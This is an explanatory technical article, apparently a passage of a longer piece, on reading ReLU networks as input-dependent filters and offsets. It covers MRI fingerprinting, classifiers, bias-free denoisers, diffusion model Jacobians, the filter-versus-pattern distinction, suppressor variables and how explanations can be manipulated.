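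MRF-Net and MRFResnet have a different limitation. Accurate estimates for clean fingerprints constrain a filter only through its inner products with j₁ and j₂. These two conditions on ten weights leave eight degrees of freedom, which only the noise in the training data can determine. In the example with three time points, the T1 filter (½, 0, 0) uses a single time point but meets both conditions. It gives the same estimates as the ideal filter when there is no noise, so low error on clean data can't distinguish the two. Its noise variance is only 12.5% higher.

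The fixed first layer may also prevent the network from forming the ideal filter, because every filter it forms must be a weighted sum of ten time courses, and a row of J⁺ may not be such a sum. Principal component analysis keeps the components with the most signal energy, which need not be the ones that separate T1 from T2. *Cramér-Rao Bound Optimized Subspace Reconstruction in Quantitative MRI* (Mao, Flassbeck and colleagues, 2023) changed the compression to also preserve the relevant parts of the derivatives. In simulations, this reduced both the bias and the variance of the estimates while discarding hardly any more signal energy.

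Researchers also disagree about how many components are enough. *CoverBLIP* gives 20 for a fingerprinting sequence of the same type (FISP), twice as many as MRF-Net uses. *Channel Attention Networks for Robust MR Fingerprinting Matching* (2020) argues against reducing the time series at all, because this loses information. MRFResnet's close agreement with matching can't show whether ten components are enough, since the dictionary it imitates uses the same ten.

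### Later checks in MRI

A direct test would compute J from the simulator and compare its pseudoinverse with the learned filters. *Cramér-Rao Bound Optimized Subspace Reconstruction in Quantitative MRI* already plots a signal from a FISP sequence with an inversion pulse, along with its derivative with respect to 1/T1, and then removes from the derivative everything that a change in T2 or signal strength could also produce. The remaining curve is the ideal filter for T1, up to scale. However, the plot is about the design of the compression and includes no learned filters.

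Another test is an ablation, which disturbs part of the input and measures how much worse the estimates become. Balsiger, Jungo and colleagues (2019), in *Spatially Regularized Parametric Map Reconstruction for Fast Magnetic Resonance Fingerprinting*, did this for a convolutional network trained on scans of patients with neuromuscular diseases. Their sequence has 175 time frames and measures the T1 of water and of fat, among other things. For each frame in turn, they shuffled the values within it, reran the network and recorded the change in error.

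For the T1 of water, the first few frames after the inversion pulse mattered most. For the T1 of fat, the frames after frame 125 mattered most, when the signals of water and fat are out of phase. Frames that followed a change in the pulse settings were also generally important. These results agree with the physics and support the idea that fingerprinting networks use the frames after inversion to estimate T1. But they come from a different sequence and a network that also uses neighbouring voxels, and Balsiger and colleagues did not compute its filters. Shuffling single frames can also underestimate their importance, because neighbouring frames contain much of the same information. And a frame can matter because it helps cancel the effect of another tissue value, like the third time point in the example.

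Their comparison of networks also shows a limit of any filter that uses only one voxel. For the T1 of water, agreement with matching (R², where 1 is perfect) was 0.92 for their network, but between 0.38 and 0.65 for three networks that treat each voxel separately, including a fully connected one similar to MRF-Net. Neighbouring voxels help to distinguish aliasing from tissue. *A Fully Convolutional Network for MR Fingerprinting* (2019) also extended MRF-Net to use them, whereas MRFResnet treats each voxel separately and relies on a better image reconstruction beforehand. In scans of test tubes with known values, with radial sampling, this reconstruction lowered MRFResnet's T1 error from 9.9% to 5.9%. Replacing the network with matching changed the error by only about 0.3 percentage points.

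More recent results also suggest that the T1 information comes early. *Adaptive Gate-Aware Mamba Networks for Magnetic Resonance Fingerprinting* (2025) compares five methods on series of different lengths. Lengthening the series from 400 to 1,000 time points lowered their T1 errors by 1 to 8% and their T2 errors by 22 to 29%. If the shorter series are the opening parts of the longer ones, the later time points add much more information about T2 than about T1. This fits T1 filters with early peaks, but methods without filters would show the same pattern.

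The variance of a network's estimates could provide the strongest indirect evidence about its filters. *Cramér-Rao bound-informed training of neural networks for quantitative MRI* (2021) explains that the Cramér-Rao bound is the smallest variance an unbiased estimate can have. In the linear approximation above, only the pseudoinverse reaches this bound. An unbiased network whose variance equals the bound must therefore have the ideal filters, as long as the noise is too small to push the input into another segment.

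Mao and colleagues trained ReLU networks to approach this bound. They used 200 noisy versions of each training example to measure bias and variance separately, and penalised a large bias or a variance above the bound. One network estimated T1 and T2 from ten components of a FISP sequence. In simulations, its T2 estimates had a lower overall bias than those from matching or from a network trained with a weighted squared error, and its accuracy and precision were similar to those of matching. Such a network is a better candidate for ideal filters than MRF-Net, but Mao and colleagues did not test its filters.

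Even if the variance were close to the bound, the filter could still differ from the ideal one. For an unbiased filter, the bound divided by the variance equals the squared cosine of the angle between the filter and the ideal one. The filter (½, 0, 0), for example, has a variance 12.5% above the bound and is 19 degrees from the ideal filter, (4/9, 1/9, −1/9). Its plot would suggest that the network ignores two of the three time points, although the ideal filter uses all three.

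## How much of the output do the filters carry, and how much the offsets?

In an ideal MRI fingerprinting network, the offset supplies most of the estimate. The balance is different in image classification and depends heavily on the network's design. Some image denoisers have no offset.

### Classifying without the offset

In a classifier, A[x] has one row per class. Balestriero and Baraniuk illustrated their matched-filter reading with images of these rows for an airplane and a handwritten 8. The images show which pixels raise or lower a class score, but not how much of the score comes from the offset. To measure that, they classified test images using A[x]x alone.

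| Network | Dataset | With the offset | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biases and batch normalisation | MNIST | 99.5% | 81.9% |
| Biases and batch normalisation | CIFAR-10 | 80.6% | 34.6% |
| Neither | MNIST | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Neither | CIFAR-10 | 76.0% | 76.0% |

One of the two networks has no offset to drop. In the other, at least 46% of the CIFAR-10 test images got the right label only because of the offset.

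The offset can also classify images by itself. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, cites a network that reached more than 30% accuracy on CIFAR-100 from the bias term alone, where guessing among the 100 classes would give 1%. An image can influence the offset only through its activation pattern, so the pattern must contain a good deal of information about the class.

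These percentages don't measure how much information each part contains, because training optimizes only their sum. Suppose the filter makes one class's score too high by 4 for every image, and the offset subtracts 4. The classifier works perfectly with both parts but badly with either one alone.

The split also depends on where zero lies on the input scale. If we subtract a fixed image m from every input and adjust the first layer's biases to keep the network's outputs the same, the filters don't change, but the offset becomes b[x] + A[x]m. In the network worked by hand, the filter contributes 2 at the input (2, 1) and the offset contributes −1. If we measure inputs from (2, 1) instead of (0, 0), the same input becomes (0, 0), and the offset contributes the entire output of 1.

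### Is a classifier a bank of matched filters?

A large offset doesn't rule out matched filters. For known signals in white Gaussian noise of variance σ², the best classifier picks the class k with the largest value of

x·sₖ − ½‖sₖ‖² + σ² log pₖ,

where sₖ is the signal of class k and pₖ is how common the class is. The second and third terms are offsets, but they are the same for every input. A network's offsets change from segment to segment.

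Differences in class frequency can't explain the results above, because the classes are nearly equal in size in MNIST and exactly equal in CIFAR-10. An offset that reflected only class frequency would be nearly the same for every class, so dropping it would hardly change the predictions. In the network with biases and batch normalisation, the offsets therefore help distinguish the classes, and the filters alone don't fully describe how the network recognises an input.

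The description fits the network without biases better, since each of its class scores is exactly the output of one filter. This network was 4.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, but it also lacked batch normalisation, which makes training easier. Later work suggests that biases themselves matter little for accuracy. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) removed them from the image classifiers AlexNet, VGG16 and a version of ResNet-50, trained these on ImageNet, and found that the biases were less important than earlier work had indicated. The paper tentatively suggests that the network learns to compensate by some kind of averaging within its layers.

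A network can reach high accuracy on CIFAR-10 without biases. *Classification-Denoising Networks* (Thiry and Guth, 2024) reports 96.1% accuracy for such a network, against 96.5% for a standard ResNet18. The network uses a smooth activation function instead of ReLU, so its scores are not exactly filter outputs.

### Filters that copy the training image

Balestriero and Baraniuk also asked which filters training would produce in an idealised network that can give each training image its own filters. This network has C classes and no offset, every image x has length 1, and the squared lengths of the C filters for one image add up to at most K. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the softmax probability of the right class.

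The loss depends on a filter only through its inner product with x. Any part of the filter at right angles to x would use up length without changing the score, so every filter must be a multiple of x. The loss falls as the right class's score rises above the others, and for a given total it is smallest when the wrong classes have equal scores. It remains to make the gap between the right and wrong scores as large as the limit K allows. The solution is

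right class: √(K(C − 1)/C) · x

every other class: −√(K/(C(C − 1))) · x.

With ten classes and K = 1, the factors are 0.949 and −0.105, a ratio of 9 to 1. Their squares add up correctly, 0.9 for the right class and 0.1 for the other nine together. (The 2018 preprint states the limit for the lengths themselves, but the solution satisfies it only for squared lengths, which the proof in the appendix uses.)

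In this idealised network, the filter for the right class is a copy of the image. This is the classical matched filter for that one image in white noise, and it need not resemble other images of the class. The "dog" filter for a photograph of an airplane would be a faint negative of the airplane and would contain nothing about dogs. A filter that looks like its input may therefore indicate memorisation rather than a general template.

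Balestriero and Baraniuk compared this prediction with trained networks by measuring the cosine similarity between images and their filters (the inner product after scaling both to length 1). As predicted, the similarities were generally positive for the correct class and negative for the others. However, a classifier with no offset is right about an image only when the correct class has the largest inner product, so much of this separation follows from its accuracy. Only similarities close to 1 and −1 would show that the filters are copies of the image.

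They then tried to move training away from this solution. Differences between images of the same class look nothing like white Gaussian noise, so they reasoned that orthogonal filters might work better than matched ones. They added to the loss a penalty that grows with the inner products between the last layer's weight vectors for different classes. This improved test accuracy without changing the architecture.

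The improvement suggests that the filters that minimise the training loss are not the best ones for new images. It is weaker evidence about orthogonal filters, because the penalty acts only on the last layer. For example, suppose the last layer has orthogonal weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the earlier layers turn an input (x₁, x₂) into (x₁, x₁ + x₂). The filters are then (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. The penalty may also help simply because it restricts the weights, as many other penalties do.

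### Attributing the output to the biases

If the offset contributes to the output, a picture of the filter explains only part of that output. Srinivas and Fleuret pointed out that methods based on input gradients can completely miss changes in a network's biases. For example, adding a constant to a class score changes the output but not the gradient.

Their full-gradient representation therefore lists the contribution of every bias alongside the input gradient. In the network worked by hand, this list shows that the offset of −1 at (2, 1) includes two larger contributions, −2 and 2, that cancel. *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation* (2021) uses the same decomposition. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) notes that a network without biases needs only the inputs' contributions.

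In a convolutional network, the bias of each kernel acts at every position, so its contributions form a map. Srinivas and Fleuret resize and process these maps and add them to the map for the input to get a single saliency map called FullGrad. After the processing, the values no longer add up exactly to the output, and they describe the map as approximate. A bright spot from a bias marks a position where influential units are on, but it doesn't directly show which pixels switched them on.

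Removing the biases also simplifies Integrated Gradients, a popular attribution method. The method averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input, often all zeros, to x, and multiplies the average by the difference between x and the reference. In a network with biases, the line usually crosses many segments. Without biases, multiplying an input by a positive number multiplies every pre-activation by the same number, so no unit switches on or off. Each segment is therefore a cone, which contains every positive multiple of each of its points. The line from zero to x then stays in one segment, where the gradient is constant, so the method reduces to multiplying the gradient at x by x.

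The gradient is therefore the same along the whole line, and Integrated Gradients gives exactly the input multiplied by the filter, value by value. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* uses this to replace many backward passes with one. It also reports that Integrated Gradients and this product give very different results for ordinary networks with biases.

### When the offset draws the picture

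Druc, Wooldridge and colleagues (2023) give an example in *SpecXAI* where the offset produces most of the output. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it, on images of a randomly rotated white square, compressing each image to just eight numbers.

In a network trained without biases, the filters had to produce the whole square, while in one trained with biases, the offset produced most of it and the filters corrected only the edges. The bias of the last layer closely resembled the main component of the dataset, which is a disc because a square averaged over all rotations looks like one.

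Autoencoders for three-dimensional shapes such as cars behaved similarly. The biases of the last two layers produced most of the reconstructed shape. The contributions of individual layers looked like noisy clouds of points, but their sum was highly structured. Druc and colleagues suspect that networks rely on biases because they are easy to train, since a bias near the output has only a few layers between it and the loss.

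The two square networks learned the same task with very different filters. So when a filter highlights only edges, the offset may be producing the rest of the output, and the network isn't necessarily ignoring the interior of the square. The ideal MRI estimator splits its output between filter and offset in the same way.

### Denoisers without biases

A denoiser estimates the clean image x from a noisy image y = x + n. Its output has one value per pixel, so A[y] has one row, or filter, for each output pixel.

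Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and Interpretable Blind Image Denoising via Bias-Free Convolutional Neural Networks*, first measured the offset in ordinary denoisers, using pixel values from 0 to 255 and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. When they trained a network for σ up to 100, the offset stayed small over this whole range, and the filters did most of the denoising. When they trained only up to 55 or 30, the offset grew very rapidly at noise levels above the training range, and the network performed badly there.

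They then removed every additive constant, including those in batch normalisation, which makes the output exactly A[y]y and the segments cones. In all four architectures they tested, the versions with and without biases both worked well at the noise levels used in training, but only the version without biases kept working beyond them. One network without biases, trained only for σ up to 10, matched the best denoisers at σ = 90.

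The cones explain part of this. A photograph with noise of 90 is nine times a faint photograph with noise of 10, so a network without biases must give an output for the first that is nine times its output for the second. If the training images include enough low-contrast patches, the network has in effect already been trained on this case. Mohan and colleagues make a related argument, that a rescaled image is still an image, but say their observations do not fully explain the generalisation.

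The benefit extended to some other tasks. Networks trained on Gaussian noise also removed uniform noise well. For images that were both noisy and blurred, removing the biases helped with new noise levels but not with new amounts of blur. The cones don't help with blur because changing its amount does more than multiply the image by a number.

### Filters that average

The filters of these denoisers are easier to interpret than those of classifiers. Mohan and colleagues found that the weights of each filter add up to one, so each output pixel is a weighted average of noisy pixels, although some weights are negative. In a uniform area, the filter averages over many pixels. Near an edge, it averages along the edge and gives little weight to pixels on the other side. As the noise increases, the filters spread over larger areas.

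The Wiener filter, a classical denoising method, also averages over a larger area when there is more noise, but it blurs edges because it uses the same weights everywhere in the image. Engineers later designed filters that adapt to edges, and the networks learned similar behaviour from examples.

Mohan and colleagues also used the singular value decomposition to examine all the filters for an image together. The decomposition expresses A[y] as a sum of operations. Each one correlates the input with one image (a right singular vector), multiplies the result by the corresponding singular value, and adds that amount of another image (a left singular vector) to the output.

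Most singular values were close to zero, so the network discards most of the input. For the rest, the left and right singular vectors were nearly the same. The network therefore roughly projects the noisy image onto the space spanned by a small set of images. These images showed features of the photograph, whereas the singular vectors with values near zero looked like unstructured noise. The clean photograph lay almost entirely within the space that the network kept.

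The sum d of the squared singular values of A[y] measures how many dimensions the network keeps. White noise of variance σ² has a total expected squared size of σ²d after passing through A[y]. For patches of 1,600 pixels, d fell roughly in proportion to 1/σ, so doubling σ should roughly double the squared error, whereas it would quadruple the error of a projection onto a fixed set of images. Measured performance agreed with this prediction.

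The calculation treats A[y] as fixed while the noise varies, although each noisy copy may lie in a different segment. Mohan and colleagues warn that their interpretations are "very local", because small changes in the image alter the activation pattern and the filters.

### What the filters of an ideal denoiser mean

A denoiser's filters have an ideal to aim for. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, use a known identity for the denoiser with the smallest possible mean squared error. Its output is the average of all possible clean images, weighted by how probable each one is given y. Its slope matrix is

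A[y] = Cov[x | y] / σ².

Cov[x | y] is the posterior covariance, which describes how the clean pixel values can still vary together once we know the noisy image.

The identity follows from differentiating the weighted average of x with respect to y. Each candidate x has a weight proportional to p(x)·exp(−‖y − x‖²/(2σ²)), where p(x) is its probability before we see y. As y changes, the logarithm of this weight changes at the rate (x − y)/σ². The derivative of a weighted average is the covariance between the averaged quantity and this rate. Here that is the covariance of x with (x − y)/σ², which equals Cov[x | y]/σ² because y is fixed.

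If two neighbouring pixels always have the same clean value, and we know nothing else about it, the best estimate of that value is the average of the two noisy values. Its error has variance σ²/2 and is the same for both pixels, so every entry of the posterior covariance is σ²/2. Dividing by σ² gives the filter (½, ½) for each pixel. If the two clean values are unrelated, because an edge runs between the pixels, their covariance is zero and neither pixel's filter uses the other pixel.

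A filter of the ideal denoiser therefore shows which pixels have remaining uncertainty that is correlated with that of the pixel it estimates. This explains why the learned filters average within uniform areas and stop at edges. An ordinary image classifier has no similar ideal to compare its filters with.

Trained networks only approximate this ideal. The finding that the left and right singular vectors nearly coincide is consistent with a covariance matrix, which is symmetric, but many other matrices are symmetric too. Low error doesn't guarantee accurate slopes, because a function can stay close to another while rising and falling much more steeply. The identity also assumes a known noise level, whereas these networks must infer it from the image.

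The ideal denoiser generally has an offset too. Suppose a pixel's clean value has a Gaussian distribution with mean 100 and the same variance as the noise. The best estimate from the noisy value y is then 50 + y/2, so at y = 100 half of the estimate comes from the offset. Photographs vary so much in brightness that neighbouring pixels usually predict a pixel better than a fixed average does. This is probably why denoisers for photographs perform almost as well without biases, while the autoencoder for squares, whose inputs all share the same centre, used them heavily.

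### Harmonic patterns

Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested how much the learned filters depend on which images the network was trained on. They trained two bias-free denoisers on separate sets of 100,000 face photographs. Diffusion models generate images by applying a denoiser repeatedly, starting from noise. Given the same starting noise, the two networks generated nearly identical faces, which did not resemble images in either training set. Networks trained on 100 images or fewer instead reproduced their training images. The two large training sets thus led to almost the same function, which therefore reflects faces in general, the network's design, or both.

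To separate these, Kadkhodaie and colleagues examined the eigenvectors of A[y]. For a symmetric matrix, these are the images that the network only scales, each by its eigenvalue. The eigenvectors with large eigenvalues were wave-like patterns that followed the contours of the face and filled its smooth areas. The waves became finer as the eigenvalues fell. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call these eigenvectors geometry-adaptive harmonic bases.

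They then used artificial images for which theory gives the best solution. The first kind had smooth areas separated by smooth contours, for which such wave patterns are known to be nearly optimal. The networks learned similar patterns, and as the noise decreased, their error fell at close to the best possible rate.

The second kind showed a disc that could vary in five ways: horizontal position, vertical position, size, brightness and background brightness. At low noise, the ideal denoiser keeps only the five corresponding directions. The network's first five eigenvectors closely matched these directions, but the network also kept unnecessary wave patterns along the disc's edge and in the background. It kept more patterns as the noise decreased, and its error was higher than necessary.

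The disc experiment compares learned slopes to a known ideal, which is the kind of check the MRI studies lacked. It shows that the network's slopes can be largely right and still contain structure that comes from the architecture. The wave patterns in the filters for faces may therefore come partly from the network rather than from the faces.

### Slopes of image generators

Graikos, Jojic and Samaras (2026), in *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians*, compared the slope matrices of three SiT models, which are image-generating transformers trained on ImageNet. The models' slopes change continuously because these are not ReLU networks, so each matrix only approximates the model near one input. To find the ten largest eigenvalues, the researchers repeatedly nudged the input in ten directions and measured how the output changed, which requires only forward passes.

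The models that generated better images had larger eigenvalues, although all the models had almost the same denoising error. Graikos and colleagues suggest that the small model produces similar images from all inputs near a given one, whereas the better models respond to small differences between inputs.

An experiment changed the eigenvalues during training to test whether they matter. One addition to the loss strengthened the model's response along the directions of its own errors, which tend to align with the leading eigenvectors. Another weakened its response to random changes. Together, they improved the small model's FID, a measure of how far generated images differ from real ones, from 59.8 to 52.4 (lower is better). Both additions helped less when they were too strong, and too large a penalty on the response to random changes made the model worse than the original. This fits the identity,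 under which the right eigenvalues depend on the data and larger ones are not always better.

Even an ideal denoiser can have eigenvalues above 1, which amplify differences in the input, when a noisy input could have come from different clean values. Suppose a clean value is either 0 or 10 with equal probability. At y = 5 both are equally likely, so the posterior variance is 25. With σ = 3, the slope is 25/9, or about 2.8, because a small change in y makes one value more likely than the other. In one example from Thiry and Guth, the three largest eigenvalues were between 2.0 and 2.8, and their eigenvectors showed large-scale features of the photograph.

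### A classifier filter with a meaning

Thiry and Guth trained one network to model the joint probability of noisy images and class labels, so that it can both classify and denoise. This also gives a meaning to the gradient of its classifier. By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of p(c | y), the probability of class c given the image, equals log p(y | c) − log p(y) plus a constant. The gradient of each of these two terms is a denoised image minus y, divided by σ². Subtracting them gives

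∇ log p(c | y) = (D(y, c) − D(y)) / σ²,

where D(y) is the denoised image and D(y, c) is the denoised image when the denoiser also knows the class. The gradient therefore shows what the class label would add to the reconstruction. For the class "airplane", it would brighten or darken the pixels whose estimates change when the denoiser learns that the picture shows an airplane.

This is the gradient of a log-probability, and it equals the filter for class c minus the probability-weighted average of all the class filters. It can look very different from a picture of the class. In one example, the two denoised images were so similar that Thiry and Guth had to magnify the difference 500 times to make it visible. Whatever the denoiser can already infer from the noisy image cancels out in the difference, including most of the object.

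## Why can a filter look unlike the signal it detects?

A filter can extract a signal perfectly and look nothing like it. Some of its weights may cancel disturbances, and others may be left over from before training. In a classifier, part of the filter may also have no effect on the predictions.

### Cancelling a distractor

Suppose that a network receives the two numbers

x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d,

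where s is the wanted signal and d is an unrelated disturbance, or *distractor*. The right filter is (1, −1), because x₁ − x₂ = s. It gives both inputs equally strong weights, although x₂ contains no information about s.

In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013), Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues use this example to warn neuroscientists against reading classifier weights as maps of brain activity. For instance, x₁ might record brain activity mixed with the heartbeat, while x₂ records only the heartbeat. Haufe and colleagues distinguish the *filter*, which extracts the signal from the data, from the *pattern*, which describes how the signal appears in the data. In this example the pattern is (1, 0), because a change in s changes only x₁.

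The filter alone does not determine the pattern. If x₁ = 2s + d and x₂ = s + d, the pattern is (2, 1), but the right filter is still (1, −1). *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) concludes from a similar example that the distractor largely determines a filter's direction.

A matched filter can even give zero weight to an input that contains the signal. For example, with the correlated noise of the first section and the signal (1, 0.8), the matched filter is proportional to (1, 0).

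Uncorrelated noise has the opposite effect. No choice of weights can cancel it, so the best filter keeps its weights small, which brings it closer to the pattern. If d has variance 4, adding independent noise of variance 4 to both inputs changes the best filter from (1, −1) to a multiple of (2, −1).

### Recovering the pattern

Haufe and colleagues recover the pattern by regressing every input on the filter's output. Let f be the filter and Σ the covariance matrix of the data. The pattern is then

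Σf / (fᵀΣf),

which is the covariance of each input with the output, divided by the variance of the output. If s has variance 1 and d has variance 4, the inputs have variances 5 and 4 and covariance 4. The denominator is 1, and

Σf = (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0).

For several filters at once, the formula multiplies by the inverse of the outputs' covariance matrix instead of dividing by one variance. For the ideal pseudoinverse filters in MRI fingerprinting, it gives j₁ and j₂, which describe how the fingerprint changes with T1 and T2.

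Haufe and colleagues tested the correction on simulated 64-channel recordings made up of 10% signal, 60% distractor and 30% noise. They trained logistic regressions and compared the weights with the true pattern.

| Weights | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Filter, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Filter, penalty favouring sparse weights | 0.65 |
| Filter, penalty on squared weights | 0.76 |
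| Patterns computed from these filters | 0.96 to 0.99 |

The penalties helped, but all the filters still had large weights in a corner that contained only the distractor.

The correction is only as good as the filter. For example, the filter (1, 0) leaves the distractor in its output, so the formula turns that filter into the pattern (1, 0.8), which wrongly includes x₂.

### Patterns in a ReLU network

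In a ReLU network, the filter changes from segment to segment, so the covariance would have to come from data within one segment. In an image classifier, a segment may contain only one image.

More data would not fully solve the problem, because the borders of a segment can create correlations. Suppose that s and d are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and that the segment contains only inputs with x₁ > 0. When s is low, d must be high enough to keep their sum, x₁, positive, so s and d are negatively correlated within the segment. The formula then gives the pattern (0.53, −0.47), which is nearly parallel to the filter (1, −1).

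Kindermans and colleagues avoid relying on single segments by estimating two patterns for each unit, one from the inputs that switch it on and one from the inputs that switch it off. Their method, PatternNet, then runs the usual backward pass with the "on" patterns in place of the weights.

They tested the patterns on VGG16. For each unit, they subtracted the estimated signal from the unit's input and measured how well the remainder predicted the unit's output. The better the estimate, the less the remainder should predict. The weight vectors captured some of the signal in the first layer, but in higher layers they did little better than random directions. The learned patterns did much better throughout.

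However, PatternNet treats the units of a layer independently, so it can fail even in a linear network. Suppose that the first layer copies x₁ and x₂, and the second layer subtracts one copy from the other. The second layer's pattern is (1, 0), which selects the unit that copies x₁. But that unit's pattern is (1, 0.8), because x₁ and x₂ share the distractor, so PatternNet returns (1, 0.8). The multi-filter version of the formula accounts for the correlation between the two units and returns the correct pattern, (1, 0).

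*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) presents PatternLocal, which instead converts the weights of a local linear approximation, such as a gradient, into a pattern. After extensive tuning, PatternLocal marked fewer irrelevant inputs as important than other explanation methods did on XAI-TRIS, a set of synthetic images in which the relevant pixels are known.

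Filters and patterns also differ inside a network. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) shows this with simulated hidden-layer values, where a distractor turns the filter for a concept away from the concept's true direction. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compares a linear probe, which is a filter, with the difference between the average hidden-layer values with and without the concept, which is a pattern. On Waterbirds, a set of bird images with land or water backgrounds, results improved steadily as the direction moved from the filter to the pattern.

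### Suppressor variables

An input like x₂, which is unrelated to the target but improves the prediction, is a *suppressor variable*. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model may need a patient's age to judge whether a reading is high. In photographs, lighting can be a suppressor.

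Suppressors make it harder to interpret a suspicious weight. A hiring model with a weight on sex may use sex to predict performance, or it may subtract an effect of sex from another input. In the second case, removing the weight would make the output depend more on sex, just as dropping x₂ leaves d in the output. *Feature salience* (2026) makes the same point about watermarks in images. A network may use a watermark as a shortcut to the answer or cancel its effect on other pixels, and attribution methods alone can't distinguish these cases.

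In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) calculated what popular explanation methods return for a problem with one informative input and one suppressor. Most of the methods, including the gradient, gave the suppressor some importance, but the covariance correction gave it exactly zero.

*cc-Shapley* (2026) explains suppressors by *collider bias*, in which two independent causes become dependent once their common effect is known. Here s and d both influence x₁, so once x₁ is known, learning d also reveals s. The correlation within the segment x₁ > 0 arises in the same way.

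Another possible remedy is whitening, which transforms the inputs before training so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) examines whether whitening removes the effect of suppressors. In the example with variances 1 and 4, symmetric whitening turns the filter into a multiple of (3, −2), so the second weight is smaller but still far from zero. Each new input is also a mixture of x₁ and x₂, which makes the weights harder to interpret.

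### Directions in which the data do not vary

Suppose a unit computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₂ is zero in all the training data, like a corner pixel in pictures of digits. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so w₂ never changes. If the target is x₁ and the initial weights are (0.2, 0.7), the trained weights are (1, 0.7). The 0.7 is left over from the random initialization and doesn't affect the unit's output on any training example.

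The same is true of any direction in which the data do not vary. The loss gradient for a first-layer unit's weights is a weighted sum of training inputs. If these inputs all lie in a subspace, the part of the weight vector perpendicular to it keeps its initial value. (Adam rescales the update of each weight separately, so with Adam this is exact only for directions along the input axes.)

Weight decay multiplies the leftover part by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the step size and λ is the decay strength. With ηλ = 0.0001, the weight of 0.7 shrinks to 0.26 after 10,000 steps and to 0.005 after 50,000.

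Adding noise to the inputs during training has a similar effect. For this unit and a squared-error loss, noise of variance τ² adds τ²(w₁² + w₂²) to the average loss. This drives w₂ to zero, though it also makes w₁ slightly too small.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, calculated the size of the leftover part for networks with one hidden layer, assuming that training changes only that layer. If the data occupy half of the input dimensions and an input switches on half of the units, the leftover part of that input's filter very probably has a length between 0.35 and 0.71 with standard initial weights. Under further assumptions, a small change to the input in the dimensions that the data do not occupy is enough to change its predicted class. The leftover part shrinks in proportion to the initial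 weights.

Real images lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. Melamed and colleagues found that 90% of the variance lies in 86 of 784 dimensions for MNIST and in 98 of 3,072 for CIFAR-10. The other directions still have some variance, so the weights along them change during training, but usually slowly.

### Changing the filters on purpose

If the outputs on the data don't determine the filters, someone can also manipulate the filters deliberately. In an example by Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, a bank decides on loans with a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. The bank then adds a third input, taxes, which always equal 0.4 times income. Since 0.4·income − taxes is always zero, the bank can add any multiple of (0, 0.4, −1) to the weights without changing a single decision. Adding 1,000 times this vector gives

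(0.9, 0.1, 0) + 1,000·(0, 0.4, −1) = (0.9, 400.1, −1000).

The classifier still discriminates by gender, but its weights suggest that only finances matter.

Anders and colleagues proved a similar result for data on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. For any classifier with bounded gradients, there is another with the same outputs on the surface and almost any desired gradients. They also retrained image classifiers for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 so that the gradient maps showed the number 42. Accuracy changed by about 0.2%.

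To fix this, Anders and colleagues project the filter onto the directions in which the data vary near the input. For the bank, the original and the manipulated weights both become (0.9, 0.086, 0.034), which reveals the discrimination. For images, they must estimate these directions from neighbouring training images or with an autoencoder. The autoencoder method took about 48 hours on four GPUs for CIFAR-10, and they expect larger images to be challenging.

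The covariance correction also removes the leftover part, turning (1, 0.7) into (1, 0), because the data have no variance in those directions. But projection does not help with distractors. It leaves the filter (1, −1) unchanged, because s and d together make the data vary in every direction.

### Adding the same function to every class score

The softmax divides the exponential of each class score by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. Adding the same function g(x) to every score multiplies the numerator and the denominator by exp(g(x)), which cancels. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) points out that this adds the gradient of g to every class filter but leaves the probabilities, and therefore the loss, unchanged.

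Suppose that two classes have the filters (1, 0) and (0, 1), and we add g(x) = −4x₁ to both scores. The filters become (−3, 0) and (−4, 1). Raising x₁ now lowers the first class's score instead of raising it, but it lowers the second class's score even more. The difference between the filters is still (1, −1), since g cancels in the subtraction.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on VGG19, an image classifier. In the altered network, heatmaps based on the class scores highlighted the upper left corner of the image, wherever the object was. Heatmaps based on the probabilities did not change.

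Subtracting one class's filter from another's removes the ambiguity that softmax introduces when comparing two classes, as does subtracting the average of all the class filters from each. Networks for regression and denoising have no softmax, so their filters don't have this ambiguity.

If class filters can be arbitrary, it is puzzling that the filters of ordinary networks often show recognisable structure. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this happens because networks learn what images of each class look like, without being trained to. One can treat a class score as the logarithm of an unnormalised probability density for images of that class. The filter then shows how to make an image more typical of the class, which need not be how the network distinguishes that class from others.

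An experiment on CIFAR-100 tested this idea with an 18-layer network that used a smooth version of ReLU. Training that brought the implied density closer to the real data made the gradients look more like the objects, and training that moved it further away made them noisier. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2% with the first kind of training and to 74.9% with the second.

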